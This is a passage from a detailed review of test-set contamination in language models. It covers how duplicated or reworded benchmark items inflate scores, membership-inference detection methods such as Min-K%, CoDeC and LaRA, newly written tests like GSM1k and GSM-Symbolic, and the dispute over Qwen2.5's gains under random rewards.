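On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely raised the score, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered it by more than 8 points. Exact copies of half the puzzles raised the score by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other. These results are hard to interpret because the model had apparently already been trained on about half of the puzzles during reinforcement learning, but they show that reworded copies don't always raise scores.

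### Are the control benchmarks good enough?

The claim that the MuSR gain is shallow rests on TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scored close to chance both before and after training. A model may improve and still score near chance on a test that is far too hard for it, so the flat score is weak evidence that nothing carried over.

*ConStat* (2024), which describes a way to detect contamination by comparing benchmarks, explains that a plain difference between scores on two tests is misleading if one test is harder, and that the relationship between the scores may not be linear. The same improvement in detective reasoning could add 20 points to an easy test and 1 point to a hard one.

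ARC-Challenge is a poor control for a different reason. It consists of school science questions, so practice on logic grids would probably not affect scores much, whether the learning was shallow or not. HumanEval is the best matched of the three controls, since it also tests the writing of short Python functions and leaves room for scores to rise. It is the only one on which the duplicates produced a large gain.

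### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A developer's training data would normally contain a much smaller proportion of duplicates than the data in the experiments above. To estimate a realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each MBPP item and drew 100 of these at random. On average, 40 were duplicates, which implies about four duplicates of each item for every 10,000 training texts.

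They therefore made four altered versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. They compared models trained on this set with models trained on clean data only and models trained on exact copies. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data, averaged over 20 attempts at each question.

| Model | MuSR items | Clean data | Altered versions | Exact copies |
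|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | With duplicates | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Held out | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | With duplicates | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Held out | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | With duplicates | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Held out | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on altered versions of test questions raised scores on the held-out items by 10 to 11 points over clean data for all three models. Training on exact copies raised scores more on the copied items, but not significantly more on the held-out items. A developer who removes only the exact copies could therefore leave most of the held-out gain in place.

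The gain depended on the number of training passes. After five passes, the altered versions changed the held-out score by −0.9 points for Olmo 3, +5.2 for Qwen3 and +12.6 for Qwen3.5. Even after ten passes, which is more than developers usually make in instruction tuning, the result for Olmo 3 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

The experiment's rate of duplicates may also be too high for MuSR, because it comes from an estimate for MBPP. MBPP consists of short beginner exercises, which people often write, while Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data and had to make their own. They also report finding tens to a hundred duplicates of an MBPP item among some 350 million texts, which would be a far lower rate, although they did not have a judge check most of those texts. The experiment shows what would happen to MuSR scores if duplicates were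 as common as the MBPP estimate, but not that duplicates have inflated any published MuSR score.

### Where does contamination end?

Palavalli and colleagues count reworded test questions as contamination, but not what a model learns about a task from other data. By that standard, the MuSR gain was contamination on the half with duplicates and legitimate learning on the other half, although the gain was the same size on both halves and probably had much the same cause.

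Other cases are harder to classify. Yang and colleagues found a training problem about Diane's age that differs from a GSM8K test problem about Emil's age only in its names and numbers. They suspect that a model trained on such pairs learns a fixed solution and generalises poorly, but they leave open whether to call this overlap contamination. A competition problem that only needs the same algorithm as a test problem is even less clearly contamination. People prepare for programming contests by working through old problems, and few would say that someone who recognised a familiar technique had cheated.

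Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection, which is that developers may prefer to cover all the common tasks in training rather than aim for a model that can handle tasks unlike anything it was trained on. The usefulness of current models suggests that this works well. For example, someone who needs a function to reverse the vowels in a word has no reason to mind that the model was trained on that exact exercise.

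They accept this as a valid position, with two reservations. Developers who take it should say openly that they have given up a standard assumption behind test scores, that the test items are independent of the training data. It is also unclear whether even excellent coverage of known tasks would be as good in practice as an ability to handle new ones. They regard benchmark gains as real, but as a mixture of wider ability and closer coverage.

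How much this matters to a user depends on how well the training data cover the user's own tasks. Suppose a model solves a share a of the tasks that its training covers and a smaller share b of those that it doesn't. If training covers a proportion q of the tasks in a test, the expected score is

score = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If a model scores 80% on tasks covered by its training data (a) and 40% on the rest (b), it will score about 70% on a benchmark with 76% coverage. A user whose tasks have the same coverage can expect roughly that result, so the duplicates don't distort the estimate for that user. A user whose tasks are only 20% covered can expect 48%.

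## Can contamination be detected without access to the training data?

Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so an outsider who suspects that a test has leaked usually has only the model to examine. Researchers use the term membership inference for deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Anyone can read a chatbot's answers, but most methods need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, and one recent method needs the numbers inside the network. Outsiders can get both from models with public parameters, but seldom from closed ones.

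### Is the text unusually probable?

Training raises the probability of the training text, so the simplest method uses the model's loss. It scores a text x of N tokens by the average log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed:

score(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A higher score suggests that the model has seen the text. The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable. Their method, Min-K%, averages the log-probability over only the E tokens that make up the least probable k% of the text:

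Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those E tokens

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* sets k = 20 for Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable k% of tokens in a text. Suppose a model gives every token of one ten-token question a probability of 0.37. In a second ten-token question, it gives eight tokens 0.9 and two tokens 0.01. The average log-probability is about −1.0 for both questions, so the loss can't separate them. Min-K% uses only the two least probable tokens in each and gives −1.0 for the first question and −4.6 for the second, so the first looks more like training text.

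A low probability is not always a sign of surprise, though, because at some points in a text many continuations are plausible. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the alternatives:

z(xᵢ) = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's whole vocabulary at that point, with each token weighted by its probability. The text's score is the average of its lowest k% of z values. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. Min-K% would treat this token the same however the remaining probability is distributed, but z depends on that distribution. If the other nine tokens share the rest equally, the actual token is the model's first choice and z is 2.0. If another token has 0.7 and the other eight share the remaining 0.1 equally,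 z is about −0.5.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text as training text when it is made up of common words, and that Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

### How often the leaked item scores higher

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a count of pairs, each with one leaked item and one clean item:

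AUROC = (pairs where the leaked item scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of 100 leaked items with each of 100 clean items gives 10,000 pairs. A method that ranks the leaked item higher in 5,600 of them has an AUROC of 0.56, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% by planting 200 examples from each of four datasets in a corpus of 27 million tokens and training LLaMA 7B on it once. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the loss. These conditions favour detection, because the corpus was tiny and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high. At a tenth of that rate, the AUROC on one of the datasets fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

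In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide a more realistic test. They trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added test items to the training data of one model in each pair, repeating each item 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They chose the items and the number of repeats at random, so the leaked items should not differ systematically from those held back. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The zlib method compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink that text.

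| Method | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Min-K% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| zlib | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, ran the same four methods on this model with items from MMLU, WinoGrande and PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56 after one copy, between 0.66 and 0.79 after 16, and at least 0.98 after 64 or more. They also compared the model with its twin that had never seen the planted items, which no real outsider could do, but the AUROC after one copy was still only 0.53 to 0.56. A single copy seems to leave very little trace in the probabilities, so a better formula may not help much.

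Contamination also becomes harder to detect as the rest of the corpus grows. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted sets of 500 texts in further training data for a small Pythia model. Min-K%++ was the best method when the other training text was 500 million tokens, but it did no better than chance with 5 billion, far fewer than the trillions that large commercial models train on.

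### Were the methods detecting dates?

Likelihood methods have looked much better on WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia. It contains 394 "unseen" articles about events from 2023 onwards, which the models they tested could not have trained on, and 394 much older "seen" articles. A method can do well just by distinguishing new articles from old ones, since the new ones mention recent years and people who were not previously in the news.

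Duan and colleagues made this criticism in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and several later audits agreed. Wei, Godbole and colleagues summarise these studies as finding that cues such as dates made the seen and unseen texts trivially easy to tell apart, and that most methods were only slightly better than guessing when both came from a random split of the same data.

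The results for Min-K%++ fit this criticism. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 over five models on WikiMIA. On MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 over five sizes of Pythia. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but no other method exceeded 0.59 on MIMIR either.

The original study contained a hint of the problem. Shi and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword the WikiMIA articles, and Min-K%'s average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. If the method had been detecting memorised wording, rewording should have weakened it considerably, whereas a difference in dates would remain. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a newer likelihood method on both WikiMIA and MIMIR.

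The same difficulty affects dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many items. An AUROC of 0.53 is almost useless for judging a single question, but with 1,000 leaked and 1,000 clean questions it would be more than two standard errors above chance. However, a slight difference in style between the two sets could easily produce the same 0.53.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) test a version of dataset inference that computes several likelihood scores for each item and trains a simple classifier to combine them. A t-test then checks whether the suspect set looks more like training data than a reference set does. On random splits of Pythia's training corpus, the method was correct in 28 of 32 cases.

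Zarzecki and colleagues then tried the method on three sizes of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, using benchmarks' test splits as the reference. It correctly flagged GSM8K's training split, which was in the instruction-tuning data. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which they say the models had not trained on. The method can produce false positives when a benchmark's training and test splits differ in difficulty or style. Some of the DROP flags may have been correct, though, since Ettinger and colleagues found DROP items in the data for Olmo 3, the next model in the series.

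### Comparing a test with itself

Oren and colleagues' method in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) doesn't need a matching reference set. As Wei, Li and colleagues note, it relies on the random order of a test's questions. A model that hasn't trained on the test should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which.

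The test runs as follows:

1. Join all the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the number of shuffles, b, that are at least as probable as the published order.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of the published order ranking this high if the model has no preference:

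p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −1,200 and all 99 shuffles score lower. Then b is 0 and p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles had matched or beaten −1,200, p would be 0.05. A test set of only three questions has six possible orders, so the published order would have the highest log-probability by chance one time in six.

The ordering test compares versions that contain exactly the same questions, so differences in date, topic or difficulty can't produce a false alarm. This makes it much more reliable than comparing two sets of texts. But it works only if the published order is arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by subject, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file.

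The ordering test can also miss much contamination, because it works only if the leaked questions appeared together and in order, as they would if the training data included a copy of the benchmark's file. Training would leave no preference for the published order if the questions were scattered over many web pages, or if the developer had shuffled the examples in an instruction-tuning mixture, even one that contained every question and answer.

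### Completion tests

Another approach is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. This needs only the model's text output, so outsiders can try it on closed models. The simplest score is the share of questions that the model completes exactly:

C = (number of exact completions) / (number of questions tried)

Exact completions are persuasive evidence of contamination when the missing part contains details that are very hard to guess. A model might complete "How many apples does she have" with "left?" because the phrase is common, but it is very unlikely to complete a whole missing sentence with the correct names and prices unless it has seen the question. A sensible control is to run the same procedure on newly written questions in the same style and subtract the share that the model completes exactly.

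Shi and colleagues mention early studies in which ChatGPT, given only a dataset's name and split, reproduced items word for word. Researchers have since prompted models with partial questions, as in the tests that raised suspicions that Qwen2.5 had been trained on MATH-500 problems.

A model's failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence that the question was not in its training data. In one of the Hubble models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make a significant difference to the loss, but the model became measurably better at reciting the passage only after 16 copies. An instruction-tuned chatbot may also answer the partial question instead of continuing it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite.

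For programming tasks, *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) looks for recall in complete solutions. A model solves the same task N times in separate sessions. The method then computes

CS = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

where g is the average similarity to the official solution, d is how much the attempts differ from one another, and s is the standard deviation of the similarity. It treats a score of at least 0.8 as high and at least 0.6 as medium. The researchers chose the weights by reasoning, not by testing them on known leaks, and they seem too generous to repetition. If a model gives the same answer every time (d = 0 and s = 0), it scores 0.6 with a similarity of only 0.2. A simple bug with one obvious fix would score close to 1 whether or not it had leaked.

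### Does another example from the test help?

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, is a more recent method from NVIDIA. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the fact that worked examples usually help a model with an unfamiliar dataset, by showing it the style and format. If the model has already trained on the dataset, an example adds little and may disturb what it has memorised. The method has four steps:

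1. Compute the average log-probability of a test item on its own.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front and compute the target item's average log-probability again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ, which is negative if the extra item made the target less probable.
4. Repeat for all N items. The score is the share with a negative Δ:

S = (number of items with Δ < 0) / N

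If the extra item lowers the probability for 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they also advise comparing several models on the same dataset. As few as 100 items give a fairly stable result.

CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999 on models with known training data, including Pythia, OLMo and Nemotron. The unseen datasets were again published after the models were trained, so this figure is open to the same doubt as the results on WikiMIA. A second experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets. CoDeC's scores for those datasets rose above 90%, including for datasets the models had not seen before fine-tuning.

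However, after a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC evidently detects familiarity with a kind of text rather than with particular items. Zawalski and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method can detect training on reworded or synthetic versions of a test. But for the same reason, a model trained on a benchmark's legitimate training split may look contaminated.

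Zarzecki and colleagues found this in practice. On random splits of Pythia's corpus, CoDeC gave high scores to both the trained and held-out parts. With OLMo 2, it flagged GSM8K's test split for two of the three model sizes, but flagged the training split, which the models had seen, for only one. Across all their experiments, CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). That is not far above chance, although the count treats an inconclusive CoDeC score as a failure.

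*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tries to show that CoDeC can identify memorised text by applying it to a version of GSM8K that differs only in its redefined arithmetic operators. All four small models it tested had CoDeC scores of 0% on this version, which the paper takes as proof that their higher scores on the original came from memorised text. This is not convincing, because an extra item with the new operators shows the model how they work, which should make the next item easier to predict whether or not the model had memorised the original problems.

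CoDeC is better suited to deciding which benchmarks to check. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used CoDeC's results to help make that choice, but still searched the training data to find what to remove.

### Why later training makes detection harder

Most of these methods assume that training made the test text more probable, which is reasonable for pretraining. But the instruction-tuning loss usually excludes the prompt, so measuring only the probability of a leaked question could miss the leak. The response may also provide little evidence, since it can be a single letter. However, developers often train on instruction-tuning data several times, which makes long responses easier to detect.

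Reinforcement learning weakens the signal further. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) explain in *LaRA* that reinforcement learning rewards a model for whole attempts at a problem and does not train it to predict a fixed text. A model may practise on a leaked problem many times without the problem's wording becoming more probable.

Their method, LaRA, looks at the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent a question at each layer of the network. They first generate K questions similar to the suspect one and blank out key information in all of them. Let Δ₀ be the change in the suspect question's vector when the information disappears, and Δ₁, …, Δ_K the changes for the similar questions. LaRA computes three measures at each layer:

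- Representation shift is (S₀ − mean of S₁ … S_K) / (standard deviation of S₁ … S_K), where Sᵢ is the length of Δᵢ. A high value means that removing the information affected the suspect question unusually strongly.
- Directional collapse is the cosine similarity between Δ₀ and the average of Δ₁, …, Δ_K.
- Representation stability has the same form as the first measure, but replaces Sᵢ with Rᵢ, the average distance of reworded versions of blanked question i from their centre. A low value means that rewording the suspect question changed its vector unusually little.

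LaRA standardises these measures against questions known to be clean, reverses the sign of the third, and averages them over all layers. It therefore needs full access to the model and some clean questions.

Gwak and colleagues tested it on three 7-billion-parameter models with public reinforcement-learning data. For each model, they compared 30 training problems with 30 problems from AIME 2026. The table shows the AUROC.

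| Method | Eurus-2 | LIMR | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Loss | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Only the result for LIMR is clearly better than chance. With 30 items on each side, the AUROC of a useless method would have a standard deviation of about 0.075, so 0.63 could be due to chance. Loss, a far simpler measure, did better than LaRA on Eurus-2.

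The clean problems also all come from one 2026 competition, so they differ from the training problems in source and date. This difference seems to affect Min-K%, which ranked the clean problem higher in about 74% of pairs on LIMR. That is hard to explain by training but easier to explain if the two groups are different kinds of text. Two more passes of training on the same 30 problems should have made them easier to detect. LaRA's AUROC rose to 0.70 on Eurus-2 but was almost unchanged on LIMR, at 0.81.

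### What can a negative result rule out?

A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected the kind of leak in question. Going by the Hubble results, if a likelihood method gives an AUROC close to 0.5 and the clean items are a good match, a model similar in size and training length to the Hubble models probably did not see dozens of exact copies of each question. But it may well have seen one, and a single copy measurably raised accuracy on three benchmarks in Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens.

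Detection also depends on when in training the model saw the items. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorised them. A negative detection result would then be wrong about the training data, but the leak might no longer affect the score.

Developers could test what a method can detect in their own model by planting some test items in the training data at known rates, which Wei, Li and colleagues propose as a way to correct scores. Outsiders have to rely on the method's performance on other models, which can vary greatly between benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on GSM8K's training split, because dataset inference did not flag it and CoDeC scores were low. Dataset inference had flagged that split in all three OLMo 2 models, which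 gives their conclusion some support. But it had also missed the training split of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models they tested.

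## Do scores hold up on newly written questions?

Researchers can write a new test and see whether a model does as well on it as on the old one, instead of looking for traces of a leaked test inside the model. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, a lower score suggests that the model has memorised some of the old questions, or that its developers fitted it too closely to the old test.

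The old and new tests must be equally hard for a drop in score to indicate a leak. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 70% on a new one. It might solve 70% of such questions and have memorised the answers to a third of the rest on the old test, which would add 10 points there. But the same scores can arise without any leak. If the model solves 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, it will score 80% on a test with three easy questions for every hard one, and 70% on a test with equal numbers of each.

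### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took a lot of trouble over this condition. Working at the data company Scale AI, they built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitates GSM8K:

1. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a specified number of steps, without using a language model.
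2. Reviewers checked each problem, and a second group of annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the problem was dropped. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108.
3. A further audit left 1,375.
4. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models find large numbers harder.

To check that GSM1k matches GSM8K, annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set with four GSM8K problems. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. If so, the drop in a model's score from GSM8K to GSM1k understates its overfitting.

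The largest drops, in tests from spring and summer 2024, were about 8 points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama showed a weaker version of the pattern. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both tests. For a model scoring around 70%, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of almost 2 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance.

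Even the models whose scores dropped could do more than reproduce memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

The good results of the leading models are harder to interpret. Zhang, Da and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not the test has leaked. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. However, a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points by remembering old ones, so a strong model may show no drop even if the whole test was in its training data.

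To see whether leaks explained the drops, they measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, but the abstract gives it as the squared correlation, which would be a much stronger relationship.

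The exceptions suggest that score drops have causes other than leaked questions. A Mistral model further trained with reinforcement learning had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Training on the kind of task being tested, or choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, can cause a drop without a leak.

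### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates whose names and numbers could change, with conditions that kept the answer a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 tests of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

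For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the altered ones. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, and the smaller effect of names would fit models that have memorised final answers, since the answer doesn't depend on the names but usually changes with the numbers. They also argue that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically, partly because scores varied so much between versions. The gap between the best and worst scores on the 50 tests was over 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

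Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, use this paper as a case study in why such claims need more statistical analysis. A simple calculation shows the problem with the last argument. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The expected spread is smaller if the model finds some templates easy and others hard, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are not surprising.

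The 21 out of 25 result is harder to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers than the altered versions, most models would do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and report that the models' arithmetic remained accurate over the wider range. Harder arithmetic is therefore a less likely explanation, though it could still have had a small effect. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

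*GSM-Symbolic* found that scores fell by up to 65% when problems included an extra clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on frontier models from 2026, found a far smaller effect when it excluded problems in which the extra clause could reasonably change the calculation. Many of the answers marked wrong had apparently come from models making sensible use of the added information.

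### Adjusting for difficulty with other models

When nobody can be sure that two tests are equally hard, other models can show how scores on them normally relate. *ConStat* does this with a set of reference models. In simplified form, one fits a curve f that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one, then calculates

δ = (score on the old test) − f(score on the new test)

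In the example above, suppose reference models that score 70% on the new test usually score 78% on the old one. The suspect model's 80% is then only 2 points higher than expected, and the other 8 points of the gap come from the new test being harder. Resampling the questions shows whether the 2 points could be chance.

The type of new test also helps identify the problem. If a model scores higher on the old questions than on reworded versions of them, it depends on their wording. A higher score on the old questions than on new ones of the same kind suggests that the model has fitted those particular old questions. If the comparison is with a different benchmark for the same skill, a higher score on the old one suggests that the model has fitted the old benchmark as a whole.

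*ConStat* reports very high contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi-34B, which come from two model families whose scores also dropped on GSM1k, and high contamination in Llama 3 70B. But it defines contamination by performance, so the term includes overfitting even when no questions leaked. The estimate is also relative to a set of reference models. If most of them had trained on the old test too, their inflated scores would become the baseline.

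### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

The most disputed case concerns Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models that researchers often use for reinforcement learning experiments. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and varied what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
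|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decides) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, though they contain no information about mathematics. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so random rewards should raise the probability of any given response as often as they lower it. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse.

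Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to a habit the model learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. But when they withheld rewards from answers with Python, the MATH-500 gain from training with wrong labels remained, so code can't be the whole explanation.

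They suggested that random rewards could strengthen a habit through clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. This may give likely tokens an advantage.

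### Had Qwen2.5 seen MATH-500?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly, shown in the table as percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
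| AMC (a school competition) | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved the problem.

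The two AIME exams make the fairest comparison, because they have the same format and differ mainly in date. The Qwen model completed 6 of 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. When it saw 80% of each question, it completed 17 from 2024 and 5 from 2025, but Llama also completed 4 and 3, so some of these shorter endings must be easy to guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a similar contrast between MATH-500 and AIME 2025 for other Qwen models, and no systematic advantage for Qwen on a set of factual questions. These results are very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 questions.

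To test whether memory also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They used 700 for training and 300 for testing at each of two lengths, 5 and 10 steps. Many answers were long decimals that a model would rarely match exactly, so they gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct value was b:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

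where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 10.5 to a problem whose answer is 10 earns about 0.73. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explained the gains on MATH-500. That conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports, because being new is not the only way long calculations differ from competition problems. A change of approach, such as writing code, might help with a word problem but do little for a ten-step calculation with long decimals.

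Some of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template greatly lowered the base model's scores, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the performance it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that, to support a claim of better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the score the untrained model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt.

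### Does memory explain the gains?

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random rewards helped Llama on two types of reasoning task outside mathematics. Contamination alone should not produce such gains on uncontaminated tests, and the paper instead emphasises how well a model can already do the task.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped training became unstable. They also cast doubt on the clipping explanation, because clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the model often improved with clipping turned off.

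But the Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the Llama model's base and teacher models showed contamination on MATH-500. They reply that a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not improve. That shows only that contamination alone isn't enough to produce gains. And Shao and colleagues did see gains in a model of that size, though more slowly.

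Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If a model gets c of G attempts right, the average loss of useful training signal is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. However, it is also 1.75 if only two are right, so the formula alone doesn't explain why weak models fail to benefit.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. The model assigned higher probability than before to the answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the full text, a combination they didn't find in Llama or OLMo. They traced the recall of answers to particular middle layers, and could raise or lower performance on contaminated questions by adjusting neurons there. On LiveMathBench the model improved only slightly, and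 it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that the gain came from better formatting.

This is good evidence that memory contributes, but one step partly assumes the conclusion. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could have improved on some of those questions for other reasons.

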